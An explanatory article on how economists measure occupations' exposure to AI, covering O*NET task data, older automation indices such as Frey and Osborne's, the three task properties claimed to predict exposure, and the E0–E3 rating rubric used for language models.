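# Task-based measures of AI exposure in occupations, and the three task properties said to predict it

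## What does it mean for a job to be exposed to AI?

In labor economics, a job's exposure to AI is the degree to which artificial intelligence could perform or substantially speed up its tasks. Economists estimate it by breaking an occupation into written task descriptions, rating each one, and averaging the ratings. Many ratings since 2023 concern large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

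An exposure score describes what a technology could do, but many readers take it for a forecast of who will lose their job. In *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, a lecture to European economists, Autor and Thompson (2024) showed newspaper headlines that make this mistake, then accused economists of making it too in a heading above pages from academic papers.

### Why economists study tasks

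Older models of technology and wages sorted workers into high-skilled and low-skilled groups without looking at the tasks they did. But machines rarely take over a whole occupation. Word processors, and later e-mail, removed most of the retyping and message-taking that once filled a secretary's day, but left scheduling, making travel arrangements and dealing with visitors. The occupation survived, but its mix of tasks changed. In 1980, the useful answer to whether a computer could do a secretary's job would have been "some of it". Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the literature on predicting automation, makes the same point about software engineers.

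Task-based measures of AI exposure assess the tasks that make up a job. The economist David Autor defined a task in 2013 as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Examples include moving an object, performing a calculation and passing on a piece of information.

Most later work builds on a framework from a 2003 paper by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They classified tasks as routine or non-routine, and as cognitive or manual. A task is routine if a worker can do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if it calls for problem-solving or complex communication. Adding up a column of figures is routine and cognitive, while fitting the same part on an assembly line is routine and manual. Arguing a legal case is non-routine and cognitive, and cleaning a cluttered house is non-routine and manual. In their model, computers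 replace workers in routine tasks and make workers more productive in non-routine ones. The model matched the data on which kinds of labor employers wanted.

The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks did not match the old division by skill. A bookkeeper's arithmetic takes more schooling than a cleaner's work, but computers took over the arithmetic first because programmers could write down its rules for a machine to follow. Machine learning weakened the need for written rules. A system that learns from examples can translate a letter even though nobody can write out complete rules for translation. Tasks that economists had classed as non-routine began to look open to automation, so whether a task was routine became a less reliable guide to whether a machine could do it.

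### What O*NET contains

To rate tasks, researchers need a list of them. Most US studies use the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a database that the US Department of Labor maintains. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), it has detailed entries for 923 occupations, and the data for 912 of these come from people who hold the job or from occupational experts.

The part that matters most here is the list of task statements, short sentences that each describe one piece of one occupation's work. O*NET's *Task Statements* file had 18,796 of them in version 30.2, which came out in February 2026. Version 31.0, from August, has 18,838, or about twenty per occupation. Three of the statements for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, from O*NET's *Occupation keyword search*, give an idea of the style:

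- "Reconcile records of bank transactions."
- "Receive, record, and bank cash, checks, and vouchers."
- "Prepare bank deposits by compiling data from cashiers, verifying and balancing receipts", followed by delivery of the money to the bank.

The task statements cover varying amounts and kinds of work. Reconciling bank records might take a clerk ten minutes or three days, depending on the business. The deposit statement combines desk work with an errand. Software can compile the receipts, but somebody still has to carry the cash. A rater who labels whole statements must give both parts the same label.

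Each task statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so a sentence that two occupations share counts twice. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a rating study on which much later work builds, gives the example of a statement about involving parent volunteers in children's play that appears under both kindergarten teachers and elementary school teachers. Researchers therefore often speak of occupation-task pairs.

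O*NET's *Task Ratings* file rates tasks in 911 occupations by importance, relevance (roughly, the share of people in the occupation who do the task at all) and frequency. O*NET classes a task as core if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3.0, and as supplemental otherwise. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks double weight when they averaged task scores for each occupation. None of these ratings measures time spent. A clerk may reconcile accounts only once a month but spend two days on it, so researchers have to estimate separately what fraction of working time AI could affect.

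O*NET also describes work more broadly through detailed work activities, which link similar tasks from different occupations. Its *DWA Reference* lists 2,087 of them in version 30.2. Rating these activities is much less work than rating nearly 19,000 tasks, but it loses information. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes a patron's check in person and an online merchant who e-mails a receipt. Eloundou and colleagues use this pair to show how imprecise ratings become at that level.

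They also worry that a list of tasks may not capture an occupation at all, a deeper problem that applies to every index of this type. Some skills needed to do a job competently may not appear in any task statement. Some tasks also depend on earlier ones, so speeding up one may achieve little while its predecessor remains slow. If tasks are a poor description of how people work, they write, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

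### Exposure, adoption, displacement, automation, augmentation

The literature uses these five words loosely, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them. Their meanings here are as follows.

- Exposure: AI could perform the task, or could substantially speed it up.
- Adoption: workers or firms actually use AI for it.
- End-to-end automation: AI carries the task from instruction to usable result with no human work in between.
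- Augmentation: AI does part of the task, or speeds it up, while a person stays involved in doing it.
- Displacement: AI takes over work that people used to do, and employers need less of their labor for it. Layoffs are one possible result, but so are slower hiring and a move to other duties.

Exposure is defined to cover both automation and augmentation. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, whether the saving would help the worker or replace them. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, take the same neutral position. Telemarketers come top of their ranking for language models, which could mean that software gives a human caller good prompts during the conversation or that a bot makes the call, as the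 score does not distinguish between the two.

One task shows how the five differ. Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters the example of an allergist prescribing medication such as antihistamines or antibiotics. They label this task as exposed, given some added software (E2 in their scheme), because a model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription and the case notes. They also explain that a human still has to make the final decision. By their judgment in 2023, the task was therefore exposed to augmentation but was not a candidate for end-to-end automation.

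That label does not mean that any allergist uses such software. A clinic might find it too expensive, distrust it, or worry about liability. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the International Labour Organization and several universities, criticizes exposure measures for assessing whether automation is feasible but leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that decide how likely and how fast adoption is. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* classes 42% of current US jobs as exposed, meaning that AI could automate at least half of their activities, but assumes that only 23% of exposed tasks will ever be worth automating.

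Displacement is a further step beyond adoption. Suppose the clinic buys the software and prescriptions take half as long. The allergist might see more patients or spend longer with each, or the practice might put off hiring a second doctor. The outcome depends largely on how many more patients come once appointments are cheaper or easier to get. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the general point that productivity gains can raise employment when lower prices lead customers to buy much more. Even if AI took over prescribing entirely, the allergist would still have patients to examine.

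The technology can also lower the skill that a task requires, which Epoch AI calls deskilling. If a nurse could prescribe with the software's help, a person would still do the task, but the allergist's training would be worth less. Epoch AI notes that much of the literature on measuring automation does not carefully distinguish deskilling from full or partial automation of a task.

### Three properties said to make a task exposed

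*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) names three task properties as "often associated with AI exposure being likely". The three come from its summary of earlier research, while the human-computer interaction paper's own survey concerns how workers feel about their tasks.

Three properties of a task are said to predict its exposure to AI. One is that "the task can be decomposed into explicit steps", meaning someone could write it out as a procedure. Another is that "the work can be partitioned into sub-tasks under human direction", so that a person can specify a part, hand it to AI and keep control of the whole. The third is that "outputs can be checked against clear rules, tests, or ground truth", where ground truth means a known right answer.

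A task can have explicit steps without human-directed sub-tasks, or the reverse, although the two properties sound alike. A program can complete a simple payroll calculation by following a written procedure, without a person directing each part. Writing a newspaper column follows almost no set procedure, but the writer can ask AI to find a statistic or suggest a headline. The idea of explicit steps is close to what Autor, Levy and Murnane meant by routine. Human direction is a newer idea, and it fits augmentation much better than automation, because a task that AI did end to end would have no person directing its parts.

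Ranjit and colleagues add a companion claim, that "few tasks can be automated end-to-end, whereas many can be augmented".

The list of three task properties said to predict AI exposure has no citation. The remark that follows it, that these properties are common in computer-based work, is supported by citations to the 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* and the paper by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The same two works are cited for the companion claim.

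Neither *GPTs are GPTs* nor the work of Felten and colleagues tests the three properties. The raters in *GPTs are GPTs* judged how much time an LLM would save on a task, not whether the task had explicit steps, whether a person could hand out its parts, or whether its output was checkable. The closest it comes to a test is a regression in the 2023 version that relates the exposure of occupations to the skills they need. Programming and writing are associated with higher exposure, and science and critical thinking with lower exposure. Programming fits the idea that tasks with checkable output are more exposed, because code either passes its tests or fails them, but writing fits it poorly. Felten and colleagues build their occupation scores from scores for human abilities such as oral comprehension. They don't rate tasks, so their results can't show whether a property of tasks predicts exposure.

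Ranjit and colleagues also point to experiments in which people set the goals and verified the results, and in which AI made the work faster or better. Penn Wharton Budget Model lists a 40% gain in speed for basic professional writing with ChatGPT and 56% for a JavaScript programming job with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. But these experiments compare people with and without AI on a single task, so they only estimate how much AI helps with that task. Testing whether checkable output matters would require comparing tasks that have it with tasks that lack it. The three properties are therefore best read as a plausible generalization from cases.

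The figures behind the companion claim are weaker than they look. The *Science* version, a page of which Autor and Thompson reproduce, estimates that LLMs with added software could fully automate only 1.86% of tasks without human oversight, while more than 71% of tasks have at least some component that such a system could plausibly complete. GPT-4 produced these ratings in what Eloundou and her co-authors call an exploratory analysis, and the ratings were "not validated with human ratings". They also date from the GPT-4 era. Felten and colleagues, also cited for the claim, take no position on automation versus augmentation, so their paper is not evidence for or against it.

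Whether only a few jobs are fully automatable also depends on the cutoff. The GPT-4 ratings sort tasks into bands by how much of the task AI could complete, and the top band is 100%. Using the same ratings, Penn Wharton Budget Model finds that AI could perform about 1% of US jobs entirely, but that it could do between 90 and 99% of the work, with minimal oversight, in jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment. Those jobs do not count as fully automatable, but a person would do only 1 to 10% of the work in them, which is far from what most people picture when they hear "augmented".

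### Reconciling accounts and calming a client

Reconciling a company's books with its bank statement has all three properties. The steps are easy to write down: match each line of the statement to a ledger entry by date and amount, list the unmatched items, find out why they don't match, and post corrections. A clerk can give the matching to AI and keep the decision about a disputed payment. At the end, the two balances must agree. This check misses errors that cancel out and payments filed under the wrong heading, but it catches a lot and takes almost no effort.

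Calming an upset client is different because the right next sentence depends on how the client took the last one, even when the company has written a script (listen, acknowledge the problem, offer a remedy). The result is also hard to check. The client may hang up politely and take their business elsewhere, and the firm may learn of it months later or never. The task's exposure to AI comes from the sub-tasks an employee can direct, such as having AI pull up the order history, draft a follow-up apology, or suggest replies during the conversation.

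By the three properties, the bookkeeping task should be far more exposed than the task with the upset client. The rules that Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters mostly support this, because they class any task that needs a high degree of human interaction as not exposed. But they also list software that suggests live responses to customer service agents as an example of exposure. A rater would probably mark the client task as unexposed if they pictured the client across a desk, but could reasonably mark it as exposed if they pictured a chat window.

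## How were exposure indices built before language models?

Researchers had been scoring occupations for automation for almost a decade when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Four of their indices influenced later work. All four draw on O*NET, but they score different things: whole occupations, work activities, human abilities, or the overlap between patents and task statements. Two of them build some version of explicit steps or checkable output into their scores, so they are weaker evidence that those properties matter.

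### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

In 2004 Levy and Murnane gave turning left against oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) concluded that automation was no longer limited to routine tasks. They proposed three "engineering bottlenecks" as the new limits: perception and manipulation (such as finding and handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They argued that almost any other task was already technically automatable, given enough data.

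For "The Future of Employment", Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt surest about. They read each occupation's O*NET description and gave it a 1 if all of its tasks could be "sufficiently specified", given plenty of data, for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them, and a 0 otherwise.

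To extend the labels to other occupations, they needed measurements that O*NET has for all of them. They chose nine variables to stand for the bottlenecks:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces;
- originality, and knowledge of the fine arts;
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

For most of these, O*NET records the level an occupation requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges into crates at speed a medium level, and open-heart surgery a high level.

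A classifier, a program that learns from labelled cases, then worked out how the nine numbers go with a 1 or a 0. For each occupation it estimates a hidden "automatability" value *f* and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of about 0.85 gives 0.7. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, a model flexible enough to let one variable matter only when another is high. An occupation gets a high probability if it resembles those labeled 1, and a probability closer to 0.5 if it resembles nothing in the sample.

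The classifier scores each occupation as a whole instead of adding up scores for its tasks. Frey and Osborne matched the probabilities to 2010 employment and found 47% of US jobs in occupations above 0.7, their high-risk group. Another 19% were between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% were below 0.3. The high-risk group included most workers in transport and logistics, office support, and production. It also included cashiers and telemarketers, whose work involves a lot of talking but, in Frey and Osborne's view, not much social intelligence.

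Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different random halves, and it averaged 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because Frey and Osborne identified the bottlenecks, picked the variables and helped with the labelling, the result shows that their judgments were consistent with each other, but not that they were right. They acknowledge that nobody can tell whether an occupation is truly computerizable until it has been computerized.

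They also write that they "make no attempt to forecast" changes in the mix of occupations. About a page later, though, they suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-risk jobs automated first, "perhaps a decade or two" out, so it is understandable that people took the 47% for a forecast.

### Suitability for machine learning

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, asked a narrower question. Their article in *Science*, *What can machine learning do?* (2017), left automation in general aside and set out what made a task suitable for machine learning as it then stood. At the time this mostly meant supervised learning, in which a system studies many examples paired with the right answers. They gave eight criteria:

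- The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
- Large digital datasets of such input-output pairs exist, or someone could create them.
- The task provides clear feedback, with goals and metrics that people can define.
- It needs no long chain of reasoning that depends on varied background knowledge or common sense.
- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of how the system reached its decision.
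- Some error is tolerable, and the answer need not be provably correct or optimal.
- The thing to be learned does not change quickly.
- The task needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

Predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan does well on most of these. An application goes in and a yes or no comes out, the bank has years of old loans to learn from, and in time it finds out which predictions were right. The task does less well on explanation, since a rejected applicant will probably want one.

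Carnegie Mellon University said the article's full checklist had 21 criteria. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, extended it to 23 statements and applied it to 2,069 detailed work activities in O*NET. Workers on CrowdFlower, an online platform for small paid jobs, read a description of each activity and rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each statement on a five-point scale. Ten people scored each activity, according to a slide deck on the project, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*.

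An activity's "suitability for machine learning" is the average of its scores on the statements. A task's score comes from the activities that O*NET links it to, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance. The weights matter very little. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, rebuilt the index with equal weights and got scores that correlate at 0.986 with the weighted ones.

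Most occupations had at least some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them. Occupation scores range from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges and mechanical drafters, but half lie between 3.40 and 3.50. Task scores vary almost three times as much, with a standard deviation of 0.31 compared with 0.11 for occupations. Much of the variation among tasks averages out within jobs, so the ranking of occupations depends on small differences.

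Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought the variation within jobs was the more useful finding. Firms could separate the tasks suited to machine learning from the rest and combine the remaining tasks into new jobs, so they argued for focusing more on redesigning jobs and less on fully automating them. They warned that their rubric covered only technical feasibility and would need updating as machine learning changed.

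### Ten AI applications and 52 abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans published their general AI index in 2021, two years before their version for language models. The 2021 index starts from ten applications in which AI was advancing quickly, including reading comprehension, image recognition, translation and abstract strategy games, and from the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe workers, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness.

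The link between the two came from a survey. As Steele and Cruz describe it, 2,000 US respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, 200 for each application, judged whether the application could be used for each ability. This gives a relatedness score *x* for every pair of application and ability. The exposure of ability *j* is the sum of its scores over the ten applications:

Aⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + x₁₀ⱼ

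The exposure of occupation *k* is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

AIOEₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

L is the level (or prevalence) of the ability in the occupation and I is its importance, both from O*NET. AIOE stands for "AI occupational exposure". Without the division, a demanding job would score high simply for needing more of every ability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two abilities, oral comprehension with an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 2. If the weights (L × I) for a call-center job are 20 for comprehension and 2 for steadiness, the job scores (6 × 20 + 2 × 2) ÷ 22, or about 5.6. A roofer's job with weights of 9 and 16 scores about 3.4. The last step rescales the scores across occupations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

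The 774 occupations range from −2.67 to 1.53 on that scale. Genetic counselors and financial examiners are at the top, followed by actuaries. But the method cannot distinguish between different uses of the same ability. Listening to a grieving client and listening to a dictated letter both draw on oral comprehension, and the survey has only one relatedness score for that ability per application.

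### Patents matched to task statements

The economist Michael Webb based his 2020 index on patents rather than people's opinions, treating patents as a record of what inventors have tried to make AI do. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, he found AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", then extracted verb-noun pairs, such as (diagnose, disease), from their titles. He also extracted such pairs from O*NET's roughly 18,000 task statements.

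Nouns are grouped under broader concepts, so a task statement about diagnosing a patient's condition could match a patent for diagnosing a disease. A task scores higher when its pairs are more common among AI patents. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's frequency, importance and relevance. Occupation scores run from 0 to 1.49, with a mean of 0.42, and marine engineers, water treatment plant operators, astronomers and physicists score highest.

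Anyone can trace one of these scores back to particular patents, whereas scores from a survey or a classifier can't be traced to their sources in the same way. However, two words carry little context. Steele and Cruz add that patents are skewed toward hardware, while many products built on a language model are hard to patent. An index based on patents will therefore tend to miss office work that people now do with a chatbot.

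### Explicit steps and checkable output as ingredients

Frey and Osborne labelled jobs by asking whether a job's tasks could be "sufficiently specified", which is close to asking whether someone could write them out as explicit steps. They also noticed that employers can change the answer by reorganizing the work. The assembly line turned an artisan's varied work into repetitive operations. Prefabrication moves construction from an irregular site into a factory, where robots can do the work. Kiva Systems, a warehouse robotics firm, solved the problem of navigation by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. So a task's decomposability depends partly on how a business has organized it, and a written task statement describes only the current arrangement.

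Their discussion of creativity includes the idea of checkable output. They wrote that programs could already produce something new, since one called AARON had made thousands of drawings that galleries exhibited. They saw the difficulty as stating what makes a drawing good clearly enough to put it in a program.

In the 2017 criteria, clear feedback is nearly the same as checkable output, and well-defined outputs help make checking possible. The 2018 rubric keeps this idea. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that one criterion is that actions and outputs "can be measured sufficiently well that a machine can learn the mapping" between them. They add that if machines take the tasks whose results are easiest to measure, people are left with tasks where it is hard to separate the quality of the work from luck, and employers may have to compensate them for the added risk.

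According to Steele and Cruz, the 23 items include how routine and rule-based a task is, along with its complexity and abstraction, the machine-readability of its outputs, the available data, and the speed and stakes of the output. Including routine and rule-based work is awkward, because a task's explicit steps should matter less than before if machine learning gets around the need for written rules, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress.

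The criterion about long chains of reasoning doesn't measure decomposability either, because it favors tasks that are already short and doesn't consider whether a long task can be split into short ones. Reconciling a company's accounts, for example, takes many steps, all of which a clerk could write down. The whole task might have been too long for the systems of 2017, but they would have been well suited to matching one payment to one ledger entry.

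Neither the eight criteria nor Steele and Cruz's list of what the rubric covers includes human-directed sub-tasks. The closest idea is the argument for redesigning jobs, but that concerns how a firm divides a job into tasks and has little to do with a worker handing part of one task to a machine.

### The circularity problem

An exposure index can't be evidence that a property predicts exposure if that property is part of the index. The 2018 scores, for example, include raters' answers about whether an activity's outputs are measurable, so activities with measurable outputs are almost certain to score as more suitable for machine learning than other activities. With 23 equally weighted statements, changing one answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" raises the score by 4/23, or about 0.17 points, which is more than the standard deviation across occupations.

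Frey and Osborne's probabilities have a similar problem. If jobs with well-specified tasks have high probabilities, that mostly reflects the question used to assign the labels.

The criteria may still be right. According to a later paper, *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market*, they came from interviews with leading machine-learning experts, who presumably knew what their systems needed. The 2018 index is useful because it applies the experts' opinion to about two thousand activities, but it can't be used to test whether that opinion is correct.

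The indices of Felten and colleagues and of Webb avoid the problem, since neither includes a rating of steps, human direction or checkability. A researcher could in principle use Webb's index to test checkability by having people who had not seen the patents rate the same task statements for checkable output, then comparing their ratings with the patent scores. But even a strong correlation would only show which tasks attract patents. A better test would compare independent ratings of checkability with records of AI systems attempting the tasks.

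Newer work has the same problem. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) measures exposure by how well a task suits reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying things and being rewarded for success. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored nearly 18,000 occupation-task pairs against a rubric. One dimension is the density and decomposability of feedback, meaning how often feedback comes and whether it can be traced to parts of the work. Another is how tangible and gradeable the output is. The rubric also places tasks on a range from code that compiles to psychotherapy, whose results are contested. These criteria all have a good technical basis, since reinforcement learning depends on a reward signal. But the index assumes the link between gradeable output and exposure, so its scores can't confirm that link.

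### Different methods, different occupations

The most exposed occupations are quite different across the four indices. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues listed them for each index and correlated the exposure scores with the logarithm of median wages. A positive correlation means that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed.

| Index | What it scores | Among the most exposed | Correlation with wages |
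|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | Data entry keyers, tax preparers, telemarketers | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Work activities | Concierges, mechanical drafters, brokerage clerks | −0.07 |
| Webb | Tasks, through patents | Marine engineers, astronomers, physicists | 0.27 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Abilities | Genetic counselors, financial examiners, actuaries | 0.54 |

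Automation threatens mainly low-paid work according to the index at the top of the table, whereas AI affects mainly well-paid work according to the one at the bottom. Steele and Cruz set Felten's index aside and found very little correspondence among the other three.

Much of the difference between Frey and Osborne's results and those of Felten and colleagues comes from what they took from O*NET. Frey and Osborne used nine variables, all describing job requirements they expected machines to handle badly. Low-paid clerical jobs need little originality or persuasion, so they score as being at high risk of automation. Felten and colleagues considered where AI applications could be useful across O*NET's whole list of abilities. Language and reasoning scored high, which raised the exposure scores of lawyers and teachers.

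The indices also differ in what a high score means. Frey and Osborne gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought machines could do the entire job, while Felten's scores don't distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one.

Smaller design choices explain some of the remaining differences between the indices. The machine-learning rubric rates high-stakes tasks as less suitable, and Steele and Cruz suspect that this lowers the scores of complex jobs. Webb's index gives higher scores to physical and scientific work because of what companies patent.

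There is a little evidence on which index performed best in its own period. Steele and Cruz cite a 2022 study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues of US job postings from 2010 to 2018. In that study, Felten's scores predicted growth in firms' AI-related postings somewhat better than Webb's or the machine-learning scores did. However, advertising for AI specialists is a sign of adoption, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

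### What happened to the occupations at risk

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a July working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, uses Frey and Osborne's risk groups to compare employment changes in 70 US occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by an average of 8% in the low-risk ones.

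The averages are roughly in the expected direction, but they obscure large differences between occupations. Among the high-risk occupations, telemarketers declined by 51% and switchboard operators by 47%, while industrial truck and tractor operators, with a probability of 0.93, grew by 28%. Employment of fashion and photographic models grew by 131% despite a probability of 0.98. Without models, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for the moderate group.

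The share of occupations that shrank also differs less than the averages suggest: 21 of 36 in the high-risk group, 11 of 18 in the moderate group and 8 of 16 in the low-risk group. Wages rose by more than a fifth in all three groups, with the largest rise (26%) in the high-risk group.

The sample is a poor basis for judging all 702 probabilities. Its occupations come from the 40 most and 40 least suited to help from Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a different ranking, so the middle is missing. The averages also appear to count each occupation equally, whatever its size, so dredge operators affect them as much as customer service representatives do. The period includes the pandemic, and Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused any of the changes.

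In 2013 Frey and Osborne treated creative and social intelligence as bottlenecks to automation, and thought that jobs needing them were unlikely to be automated within a decade or two. Later findings cast doubt on this. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as human-written ones. They also cite a 2025 study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. Frey and Osborne had given writers and authors a 0.038 probability of automation, and editors 0.055. Both occupations are now among the top 40 in the Copilot ranking.

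## How are tasks rated for exposure to language models?

None of the indices built before ChatGPT were designed to measure exposure to language models. Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked raters whether a person with access to an LLM could do each task in half the time or less at equal quality. They labeled each task according to the answer, then averaged the labels to give each occupation a score. Researchers still rely on these labels in 2026, although the AI system the raters had in mind is badly out of date.

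### The four labels

Raters had to picture a worker of average skill with a laptop and any other software or hardware mentioned in the task statement. The model was OpenAI's most powerful at the time. It could only read and write text, could accept at most about 2,000 words of input, and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. The raters then chose one of four labels.

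- E0, no exposure: the LLM cannot halve the time, or could do so only by lowering quality. Tasks that need a high degree of human interaction also belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: the LLM alone, through an ordinary chat window, can at least halve the time. Examples are translating a text, editing code to a specification, and summarizing a document of medium length.
- E2, exposure with added software: the LLM alone is not enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would halve the time. Such software might search a company's own files or fetch current facts from the internet.
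- E3, exposure with image capabilities: the LLM needs help from a system that can view, caption and create images. Eloundou and colleagues kept this label separate to make rating easier, then merged it with E2 in all their analyses.

"Equal quality" means that the recipient of the work would not notice, or would not care, that an LLM had helped. The rubric does not specify how much time to allow for checking the result. This matters in a field like law, where the paper notes that the models' usefulness depends on whether lawyers can trust an answer without going back to the original documents. A rater who pictured a lawyer rereading every cited case might choose E0 for a task that another rater marked E1.

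Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% cutoff somewhat arbitrary. They wanted a threshold that raters could easily apply, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. The cutoff loses information, because a task on which an LLM saves 45% of the time gets the same label as one it doesn't speed up at all, such as laying bricks, and a 55% saving counts the same as a 95% saving.

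The examples given to raters show how to apply the categories. Repairing products after an inspection is E0 because more than half of the work must be done by hand. Booking a restaurant table is E2. A chatbot adds little to existing reservation software, but someone could build a tool that books through that software on request. Negotiating a contract is also E2, on the grounds that each side could write down its position and have an LLM resolve the dispute. The explanation includes the caveat that many people would have to agree to work this way. E2 is a generous category because raters only have to be able to easily imagine the software.

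### How far people and GPT-4 agreed

The human raters were Eloundou and her co-authors, together with annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They labeled the 2,087 detailed work activities and a subset of the 19,265 tasks in the version of O*NET they used, then applied the activity labels to the remaining tasks. The annotators mostly did not know which occupations an activity came from. An early version of GPT-4 rated every occupation-task pair, using a slightly different wording of the rubric that the researchers had adjusted to bring the model's answers closer to a sample of human labels.

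People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 80.8% of cases, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each gave the label to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22. The published percentages imply that both chose E1 for about 5% of all tasks, or about a fifth of the tasks that at least one of them labeled E1.

Human and GPT-4 ratings matched much better on whether a task was exposed at all, counting E1 and E2 together. They agreed 82.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and their correlation was 0.65. The ratings were therefore similar on which tasks language models might eventually speed up, but not on which ones a chatbot could already speed up in 2023.

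The raters often had difficulty agreeing on meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits, on decisions and counseling, where a rule or norm calls for human judgment, and on tasks that older software already handles. Eloundou and colleagues use the human ratings for their main results but do not treat either set of ratings as the truth. Their annotators knew language models well but knew little about most of the occupations.

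Ratings by a model can also be unstable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had newer models label O*NET tasks and varied only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. More than 20% of the labels changed. When the models also received news articles, research abstracts and facts about the occupation, fewer than 1.6% of the labels changed, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

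### From task labels to an occupation's score

To score an occupation, researchers give each label a value and take a weighted average over the tasks:

Score = Σᵢ wᵢ × vᵢ

Here *w* is the weight of task *i*, and the weights add up to 1. The value *v* is 1 for E1 and 0 for E0. For E2 (including E3) it is a number δ between 0 and 1. Eloundou and colleagues report three versions:

- alpha, with δ = 0, counts E1 alone and serves as a lower bound;
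- beta, with δ = ½, counts E1 plus half of E2 and is their main measure;
- zeta, with δ = 1, counts E1 plus all of E2 and serves as an upper bound.

Take an invented office job with four tasks, weighted by the share of working time each one takes.

| Task | Time share | Label | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters to customers | 0.40 | E1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Find answers in the company's files | 0.30 | E2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
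| Receive visitors | 0.20 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Translate notices | 0.10 | E1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Whole job | 1.00 | | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The labels imply only that a chatbot could at least halve the time spent on drafting and translating, which make up half the job. That would save at least a quarter of the working time. The saving would be at least 40% if somebody also built the software for searching the files. A beta of 0.65 therefore does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job.

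The choice of ½ for E2 is a judgment about how much to count software that may not exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues chose it to reflect the extra investment such software needs, but they did not measure that investment. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write that the weight "is not an empirical quantity", and the number of workers who count as exposed depends heavily on it. The weight also gives some very different jobs the same score. A job made up entirely of E2 tasks gets a beta of 0.50, and so does a job that is half E1 and half E0, though a chatbot alone would help much more with the second.

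The best measure depends on the purpose. Alpha suits someone who wants to know which tasks a worker could speed up now, while a government planning training for the next ten years might prefer zeta. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, counts both E1 and E2 tasks as exposed, which amounts to setting δ to 1.

### What the 2023 ratings found

Human raters classified 15% of US tasks as E1 and 47% as either E1 or E2. GPT-4 classified 14% as E1 and 56% as either E1 or E2. Newspapers reported the results based on beta, in which about 80% of workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

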